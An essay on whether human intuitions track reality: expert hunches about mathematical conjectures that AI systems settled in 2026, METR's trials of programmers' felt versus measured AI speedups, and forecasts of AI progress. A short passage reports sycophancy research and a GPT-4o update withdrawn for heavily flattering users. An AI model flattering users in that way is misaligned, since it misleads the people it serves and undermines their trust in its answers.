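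Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs with a large difference in score, which raised estimated agreement to 77%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. The model's lower score on *TASTE* does not show that it is worse at picking proposals that will succeed, because nobody carried out the proposals, and Wen's experts were wrong about half the time even though they agreed with one another more than expected by chance.

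*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers researchers went on to publish in 2026. The proposals overlapped with those papers' ideas only 18% as much as the papers overlapped with one another. They often addressed the same problems as the papers but rarely proposed the same solutions. Overlap is a doubtful measure of quality, though, because human reviewers gave the worst ratings to Llama 4 Scout, the model with the most overlap. The six models tested also did not include the strongest available.

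Reviewers who were not told which documents came from AI gave the AI proposals 50 out of 100 for expected success and the human papers 71. Wen's experts did no better than chance at this kind of judgement. The reviewers also recognised 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, which may have affected their scores. Zhong and colleagues also mention earlier work in which experts initially rated AI ideas above human ones, but that advantage shrank once researchers had carried the ideas out.

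## Mathematicians' hunches about unsolved problems

A proof settles a mathematical question, so mathematicians have less room to argue over results than AI researchers, who can dispute whether a benchmark showed which of two ideas was better. Mathematicians also hold firm opinions about statements that have gone unproved, sometimes for a century or more. In 2026 AI systems settled many of these statements. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months.

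This would be an excellent test of mathematicians' hunches if someone had recorded the hunches beforehand, but such records are hard to find for most of the famous problems.

### Believing a statement without a proof

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In August 2026 nobody had proved it, but the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that he understood pretty well why it is true. He based his explanation on a model that treats the primes as if they were scattered at random.

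Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. There are about n/2 ways to split n into two parts, so if the primes really were random, the number of splits with two prime parts would be about

n / (2 × (ln n)²)

For n = 100, this estimate gives two or three splits, but the true number is six (3 + 97, 11 + 89, 17 + 83, 29 + 71, 41 + 59 and 47 + 53). For n = 1,000,000, it gives about 2,600. A more careful model accounts for facts such as nearly all primes being odd, and Gowers says its predictions agree closely with the computed data. The conjecture would fail at a large number only if none of the thousands of expected splits existed. A chance failure is more plausible at small numbers, but computers can check those directly.

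Gowers adds that this understanding would only help a little in proving the conjecture. Mathematicians can have good reasons to believe a statement long before they have any idea how to prove it.

Testing a conjecture on examples gives better evidence when the examples are well chosen. Gowers quotes a tip from Ryan O'Donnell's textbook on Boolean functions, which turn a string of yes-or-no inputs into a single yes or no. O'Donnell advises testing any conjecture on a few standard functions, such as majority vote and "dictators", where one input decides everything. If the conjecture holds for those, "it's probably true." The advice is sound only if those functions would expose most false conjectures, and people learn whether they would by watching conjectures fail.

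Analogies can mislead. Complexity theorists study P, the problems a computer can solve reasonably fast, and NP, the problems where it can check a "yes" answer reasonably fast. In the older theory of computability, which sets no time limit, a computer that can confirm both "yes" and "no" answers can also solve the problem. By analogy, a problem with fast checks for both answers should be in P. The theorist Lane Hemaspaandra found this analogy tempting but rejected its conclusion, as did 72% of the people who answered the same question in a 2019 poll. One respondent argued that factoring large numbers has fast checks for both answers but seems highly unlikely to be in P.

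That reason depends on how much weight failed attempts deserve. Another respondent thought a fast method for factoring probably doesn't exist, because so much research had gone into the problem. Peter Shor, who found a fast factoring method for quantum computers, saw no real reason why an ordinary computer shouldn't have one too. On the other hand, Gowers says that after many failed attempts to prove a statement, mathematicians often begin to feel that it has no particular reason to be true.

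### Intuition as a forecast of longer arguments

In *Argument, intuition, and recursion* (2018), Paul Christiano tries to explain how people can train their intuition on questions they can't check against the world. His first example is an economist who works out the effects of a steel tariff with a simple textbook model. After enough such exercises, she can guess the model's answer without calculating it. She then uses these quick guesses to consider more complicated arguments, such as which of ten possible changes to the model would matter. Working through those arguments trains her to guess their results too, so she can take on still longer ones.

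Each time someone finishes an argument, they have a better answer to the question they asked. If the answer surprised them, they also adjust the intuition that misled them, which changes their guesses about many other questions. Christiano thinks nearly all the value comes from adjusting intuitions. He finds this easiest to see in mathematics, where he developed a feel for tools such as the Fourier transform almost entirely through practice.

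On this account, a hunch is a quick forecast of what a long argument would show. It adds no evidence, and anyone who worked through the whole argument could ignore it. The method can't reveal anything the assumptions don't already imply. This is a serious limitation for the economist, who may become very good at predicting the results of a model that is wrong about steel. It matters much less to a mathematician, because theorems are what follows from the assumptions. Mathematics should therefore be the most favourable case for this kind of training. Christiano acknowledges that he has little empirical evidence that the training works.

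He also suggests how two people who disagree could train each other. Alice and Bob break their question into smaller ones, find the one they disagree about most, and repeat until an observer, Judy, can judge the answer herself. At least one of them finds that they mispredicted Judy's view, and adjusts. After enough rounds they should agree or at least know how far to trust each other. But all their feedback comes from what Judy finds convincing, so they will also learn any blind spots she has.

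Even within mathematics, the account is harder to apply to famous open problems. Mathematicians get their feedback from completed arguments, but these problems are famous because nobody has been able to solve them. In Hogarth's terms, the setting where mathematicians learned may not match the one where they are guessing.

Mathematicians also need hunches about whether an approach is making progress. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Gowers calls this ability a "nose" and thinks AI systems have less of it than people do. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so reading them is a poor way to develop it.

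Experts can be right that a conjecture is true but wrong about how it will be proved. The Riemann hypothesis says that the important zeros of a certain function, which govern how regularly the primes are spaced, all lie on one line. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that they all lie within a fixed distance of that line. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called this an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". The proof of the full hypothesis did not come until six weeks later.

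### Opinions on record before the answers

The best record of prior opinion is a series of polls by the computer scientist William Gasarch, who asked theorists whether P equals NP. The third poll appeared in 2019 in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*.

| Poll | P ≠ NP, share of all answers | P ≠ NP, share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 61% | 87% |
| 2012 | 83% | 91% |
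| 2019 | 88% | 88% |

Among respondents who took a side, opinion hardly moved between 2002 and 2019. In 2002 nearly a third of all respondents said they didn't know or gave some other answer, but the 2019 online form offered only yes or no. *Guess Which Way?* (2024), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, nevertheless takes the first column as a sign of growing confidence.

In 2019 Gasarch separated out the people he knew had thought seriously about whether P = NP. Of these experts, 99% said P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the others. The gap was much wider on whether P = BPP, which would mean that letting a computer flip coins doesn't help it solve more problems in reasonable time. Of the experts, 98% believed this, compared with only 60% of the others. Perhaps the others had absorbed the experts' view on P and NP, which computer science students hear, but had not heard their less famous view on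 BPP.

None of this shows that the experts were right. P versus NP is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, but it is not among the three that Christina Pagel, in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), counts as solved by the end of November 2026.

In the 2019 column, Gasarch suggested that slowing progress on such questions might explain why so many people doubted that P equals BPP. His example was L = RL, the claim that coin flips add no power to a computer with very little memory. He wrote that it seemed harder to prove than it had ten years earlier, and added, "Maybe it's not true!" In October 2026 OpenAI proved a stronger statement, L = BPL, as Scott Aaronson reported on his blog, so slow progress had been a poor reason to doubt L = RL.

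The more famous results of 2026 look worse for mathematicians' intuition:

| Conjecture | Roughly what it says | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | The zeros that govern the spacing of the primes lie on one line | Proved |
| Unique Games Conjecture | A certain puzzle is hard even to solve approximately; if so, no fast method can beat the standard approximations for many other problems | Proved |
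| Jacobian conjecture | If a polynomial map changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it | Refuted in three or more dimensions |
| 3SUM hypothesis | Finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about n² steps for n numbers | Refuted |
| All-pairs shortest paths hypothesis | Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps | Refuted |
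| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | A fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron | Refuted |

The 2019 poll did not ask what people believed about any of these. Four respondents chose the Riemann hypothesis as the other problem they most wanted to see solved, and two chose the Unique Games Conjecture, but this shows only what interested them. A news story reposted in Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87 year old mathematical conjecture* reports that academics spent decades trying to prove the Jacobian conjecture. That doesn't establish that they believed it, because the story's writer already knew the answer and people can try to prove a statement without being sure it is true.

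Theorists also used the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses as working assumptions to derive limits on how fast computers could solve many other problems. People can rely on such an assumption without much confidence in it. In the 2019 column, the theorist Paul Beame said that researchers had "a lot riding on" a similar assumption, SETH, but that it could plausibly be false. He thought it was worth asking people about, and Gasarch offered to include it in his next poll if reminded.

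Some of these refutations are also very narrow. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams reported in October 2026 that the exponent in the running time for 3SUM falls from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps, if we ignore fixed overheads. Someone who believed that no method could be much faster would be marked wrong on a yes-or-no question, although they were right for practical purposes. Later methods may be faster.

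### Checking the Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is easy to prove in one dimension. If a polynomial has the same nonzero slope everywhere, its graph is a straight line, and so is the graph of its inverse. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether something similar holds in higher dimensions, where the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope. This determinant measures how much a polynomial map stretches volumes near each point, and it is negative where the map also flips them over.

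The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the counterexample with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and posted it on X in July 2026. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he thanked the model for working during the World Cup final. The map turns a point (x, y, z) into a point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
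- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The point (0, 0, −¼) goes to (−¼, 0, 0), since every term that contains x or y vanishes. Now take (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −½, and the three coordinates are:

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −¼
- −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map sends both points to (−¼, 0, 0). No other map can undo it, because that would mean sending one point back to two different points.

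The remaining step is to check that the determinant is the same everywhere. At the origin, the rates of change of the three coordinates form the rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), whose determinant is −2. Showing that it is −2 at every other point takes about a page of school algebra, in which all the terms with x, y and z cancel. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed this with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They also extended the counterexample to every higher dimension, but the counterexample does not settle the two-dimensional case.

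Alpöge's counterexample was 216 characters long. When he and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, the formal proof ran to 17 million lines of code, according to Pagel.

### Why the share of counterexamples is not an error rate

When Gowers wrote his post in August, almost all the most famous problems that AI had solved had been settled by counterexamples. This was no longer true by December. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno Phil oSoph, 2026) quotes his count that AI systems, or people working with them, had resolved 88 of those 300 problems in 2026. The share of counterexamples was similar in OpenAI's large October release, at 78 of 372 problems (21%).

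Some of the refuted statements had few believers, so it doesn't follow that experts are wrong about a fifth of unproved statements. For example, OpenAI found the first group that is not "sofic", meaning roughly that finite groups cannot approximate it well. Gowers doubts that many experts had strongly believed that every group was sofic, and several had proposed ways to construct an exception. His impression is weak evidence because he gave it after the fact. He has better evidence about his own judgement on another of the results, which showed that certain numbers in Ramsey theory grow faster than exponentially. He had once worked on that problem and concentrated on what turned out to be the right direction.

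Deciding what to count as a counterexample also takes judgement. Almost any theorem can be rephrased as a claim that some object exists, and Gowers shows that two results with nearly the same logical form can seem different in kind to every mathematician. He thinks people are more inclined to say "counterexample" when they had good reason to believe the disproved statement. A count of counterexamples would also miss general proofs that surprised experts.

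The problems that AI solved are also not a random sample. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. Even if experts had believed all 78 refuted statements, they would make up only 2% of the problems posed, and nobody knows the answers to the other 3,600 or so.

False conjectures may well be easier to settle than true ones, since a single counterexample is enough to refute them. Suppose, for illustration, that experts believe 100 conjectures, 90 of which are true. If AI systems refute half of the false ones and prove a tenth of the true ones, they will produce five refutations and nine proofs. Refutations then make up 36% of the results, although the experts were wrong about only 10% of the conjectures. A system that was better at proofs could produce the opposite bias.

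People can be confident that a statement is true and still expect that, if an answer comes soon, it will be a refutation. Gasarch's poll asked people who believed that P ≠ NP to imagine three wise colleagues telling them that somebody had resolved the problem, without saying how, and to guess which way it went. A fifth of the 89 respondents switched to P = NP, and Gasarch said he would have done so too. A clever algorithm might be found any day, while a proof that none exists seemed very far off.

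Claimed solutions to the P versus NP problem show a similar pattern. In *our thoughts on pnp* (2020), Ken Regan counts 62 claimed proofs that P = NP and 49 that P ≠ NP, although only about one in ten of the theorists in Gasarch's polls thought that P = NP. He suggests that people can more easily imagine they have found one method that works than that they have ruled out every possible method.

### Whether anyone had looked

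A shared hunch could also survive because nobody tries hard to refute it. If most mathematicians think a conjecture is true, each of them may sensibly try to prove it rather than look for a counterexample. If nobody has found a counterexample after fifty years, the hunch would then seem better supported than it is.

The more likely a search was to refute a false conjecture, the more its failure should raise your confidence that the conjecture is true. If you were 80% confident beforehand, and the search had a 50% chance of refuting the conjecture if it were false, your confidence should rise to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 89%. If that chance was only 5%, your confidence should rise to 81%.

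The unit distance problem is probably the best example of a neglected search. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that a known arrangement was close to the best possible. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, says that most mathematicians agreed with him and that this shaped what they tried. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026. This explanation fits a reaction to several AI solutions that Gowers describes, in which experts are amazed at first, then realise that a specialist with the right small hint could have found the answer quite easily.

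But other cases count against it. After ChatGPT refuted the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, a 30-year-old problem in graph theory, someone quoted in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* recalled spending many weeks trying both to prove and to disprove it. Gowers also points out that trying to prove a statement can be a good way to find a counterexample, because the step that fails shows what a counterexample would have to look like. Many people who seemed to be working only on proofs may therefore also have been searching for counterexamples.

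The Jacobian counterexample may have been hard to find even though it is short. It has degree 7, and three polynomials of that degree in three variables have 360 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try. A person could have searched for years in the wrong part of that space, so the 87 years without a counterexample could be due to either neglect or bad luck.

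Mathematicians can believe a hunch and still make time to consider that it might be wrong. András Salamon, who answered Gasarch's 2019 poll, believed that P ≠ NP, but he aimed to spend one working day in ten exploring what would follow if P = NP.

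## Programmers' sense of how much AI speeds them up

In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether programmers can tell if AI tools save them time. Programmers ought to be good judges of this, because they learn within minutes whether a piece of code works, and many have used the tools every working day for a year or more.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 programmers who maintained well-known open-source projects averaging more than a million lines of code. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The tasks took about two hours on average.

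A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools, or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

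For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the answers were:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The measured figure allows for some tasks being harder than others. The researchers fitted the equation

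log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The effect of AI on the time taken is e^β − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17. Without this correction, the tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by the developers' own forecasts they had also been slightly harder.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few developers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so AI may have barely slowed them down. It is more certain that they overestimated AI's benefit. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, developers who thought AI had cut their time by 20% were wrong by 22 percentage points.

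These developers were fairly good at judging how long a task would take. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. They had years of feedback on how long it takes to fix a bug in their own project, but none on how long the same bug would have taken with a different tool. In Hogarth's terms, their work was a kind environment for learning to estimate task times, but a wicked one for learning to estimate how much a tool changes them.

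The developers' own records contradicted their impression of how AI affected their speed. The 19% slowdown comes from the times they reported for each task, and these were accurate. Where the researchers could check them against screen recordings, the reported times implied a slowdown of 24% and the recordings 25%.

But a single developer could hardly have seen the slowdown in her own records, which covered about eight tasks with AI and seven without. If the time she needs commonly varies by a factor of two from task to task, chance alone could easily make her two averages differ by 40%. To detect a 20% difference with any confidence, she would need more than a hundred tasks of each kind, unless she corrected for their difficulty as the researchers did.

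### Where the error could come from

The trial measured the error but did not establish its cause. The most obvious possible cause is the lack of a comparison, because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without. A developer who correctly remembers that a task took 119 minutes, and believes that AI saved 20%, must imagine that it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI. It would actually have taken about 100. Since the developers recorded their actual times well, this imagined figure is a likely source of the error.

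People may also confuse effort with time. One developer in the trial said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems. A third developer noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests they got something from it besides speed. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), a study that surveyed developers twice, one participant described boring mechanical tasks as "10x less effort" with AI, which could be true even if the tasks took just as long.

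Another suggested explanation, that people do not count the time they spend waiting for the AI, cannot account for much of the gap. In the recordings, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting, or five of the 119 minutes, and another 9%, or 11 minutes, reviewing and cleaning up what the AI had written. A developer who forgot all of this would still remember spending 103 minutes rather than 80.

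The developers may also have mostly repeated what they had expected. They forecast a time saving of 24% and later reported one of 20%, so weeks of experience had barely changed their estimate.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons why AI slowed the developers down and found some support for five. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, and the AI was unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The AI also lacked their tacit knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because old data depended on it. The fifth reason was overconfidence, since people who believe a tool is saving them time keep using it when it isn't.

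Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes the misjudgement partly to inexperience with AI. There is little evidence for this in the trial. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who had not, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours did work faster with AI. But after publication, a second developer said that he too had more than 100 hours of experience, and including him lowers that group's estimated gain from about 25% to roughly zero.

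### Developers who would not work without AI

The 19% slowdown is out of date, because AI tools have improved greatly since early 2025.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup.

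Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for the study. Some declined to take part, although the lower pay of $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Another skipped every task for which AI was forbidden.

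For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. It saves 26% over all ten, but if she keeps the two it helps with most out of the trial, the measured saving will be 10%.

The refusals show how strongly developers believed in the tools, or how much they enjoyed them, but the first trial had found that such a belief could be wrong. Timing the work had also become harder because some developers did other work while an AI agent finished a task.

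METR's latest experiment, a pilot published on 30 November as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from a better model on one task, and the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

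The best company-wide estimate comes from METR's study of Anthropic between August and October 2026. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It is also hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

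### Whether the gap has lasted

Later evidence, like the first trial, suggests that people report larger gains than measurements show. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, found that perceived effects of AI on programmers' productivity were more positive than objective ones. *Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, found that the highest estimates came from users and vendors and the lowest from independent measurements, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes.

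The reviews are weaker evidence than the trial because they compare different people using different tools. In May 2026, METR wrote that it knew of only one study, its own, that had collected both felt and measured effects from the same people.

From February to April that year, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both could be right, since people use AI for jobs they would not otherwise have bothered with, such as making an attractive dashboard for their data. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial, though they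 may have overcorrected.

At Anthropic, 130 employees gave a median estimate in March 2026 that AI had multiplied their output by four. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the real figure is somewhat lower. Kwa tried to infer it from the amount of code the company's staff produced, which had risen eightfold. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. In a standard economic model, output then rises by

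8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

He settled on about 2.5 after allowing for AI speeding up routine code more than important code. If AI also writes longer code for the same purpose, the figure could be close to 2. Some of his colleagues at METR do not accept the model, and AI's help with other work would raise the figure, so this is only weak evidence that the employees' estimate was too high.

Part of the gap may arise because programmers see only their own part of the work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar loss across 718 firms. When programmers used AI agents, their colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back. A programmer could therefore honestly report a large gain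 when the firm gained much less.

Programmers' sense of how much time AI saves them can also change for reasons other than the quality of the tools. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26%, though the tools had not become worse. Developers may have been spending more time correcting AI output, or they may have forgotten what working without AI was like.

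Researchers who try to estimate the time saved from finished work face the same problem as the developers. Epoch AI, a research group, asked language models to judge how long engineers' AI-assisted work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

### Which model is better

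People also form impressions of which AI model is best, and here it is easier to hide the labels. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings, using the formula

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two models' ratings. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang added terms to a − b for differences in length and in formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists. If two models are equally good but a longer answer adds 0.25, the longer one wins 56% of the time. They found that length swayed voters far more than formatting did.

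Correcting the ranking for style moved two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The correction may go too far, because some answers are longer for good reasons and voters are right to prefer them.

Flattery has a similar effect. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed people's choices between pairs of answers and found that people tended to prefer the answer that matched the user's existing views. Hiding the models' names does not prevent this.

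Even so, impressions sometimes catch problems that tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update.

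Those testers could notice changes that someone voting on a single answer could not, because they had used earlier models for a long time. People who use a model for weeks also find out whether its answers were good. Parrott and Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, recall that the first version of Fable was the most powerful coding model they had tested, but slow and hard to understand. Their complaint seems to have been accurate, since Anthropic later advertised that Fable 5.2 was faster and communicated more clearly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that model no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes but well worth using for long or difficult tasks, a difference that a single overall score would not show.

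However, reviewers like these know which model they are using and have usually read what others think of it, so their verdicts may partly reflect those opinions. They are probably most reliable about what they observe directly, such as whether an explanation is clear. They have much more trouble telling whether the model has saved them time, as the developers in METR's trial did.

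## How different groups' forecasts of AI progress turned out

Programmers had trouble judging how much time AI saved them because they never did the same task both with and without it. Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check because people can predict what score AI systems will reach on a published test by a certain date, and on that date everyone can see the actual score. Since 2022 several groups have made such forecasts in writing, and enough of the dates have passed to compare them.

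### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then joined groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. Each group of superforecasters later merged with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated again before submitting new forecasts. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

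Most of the questions concerned distant dates, but by mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
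| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Yet over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been around the 3rd percentile of participants.

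Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules. One was to predict no change, and the other was to extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Tetlock's political experts had also lost to crude extrapolation.

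### A survey about 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely and looked only a year ahead did better. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 respondents, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, who were recruited mostly through the social network X and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which reviewed the results, 73% had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. The respondents were also unusually bullish, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

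| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

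OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the SWE-Bench score to about 72%. Respondents who answered after that had much less progress left to predict. Even so, the forecasts were good. The largest miss, on Cybench, occurred partly because many respondents wrongly thought that companies would not want to publish high scores on a test of hacking.

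They did worse on revenue. The median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

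The same people overestimated how much the public would care. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began monthly surveys of a large panel known as LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel has 339 experts, including prominent computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and company staff, as well as about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, with extra prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, so the answers were considered, though not deeply researched.

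The panel expected large changes, but thought they would come later than they did. In mid-2025, when the best FrontierMath score was 19%, the median expert predicted 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI systems had reached 94% by September 2026. He had been more bullish than most of the panel, but had predicted only 32% by the end of 2026.

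A forecast about programming failed even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI systems to score 14% on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's article pointed out, so the result is less dramatic than it looks. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the best earlier models had solved one each and three between them.

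Revenue again grew faster than forecasters expected. According to Todd, superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

The largest errors were about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The median in the previous year's survey was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The expected date had therefore moved later during a year of rapid progress. OpenAI's system solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

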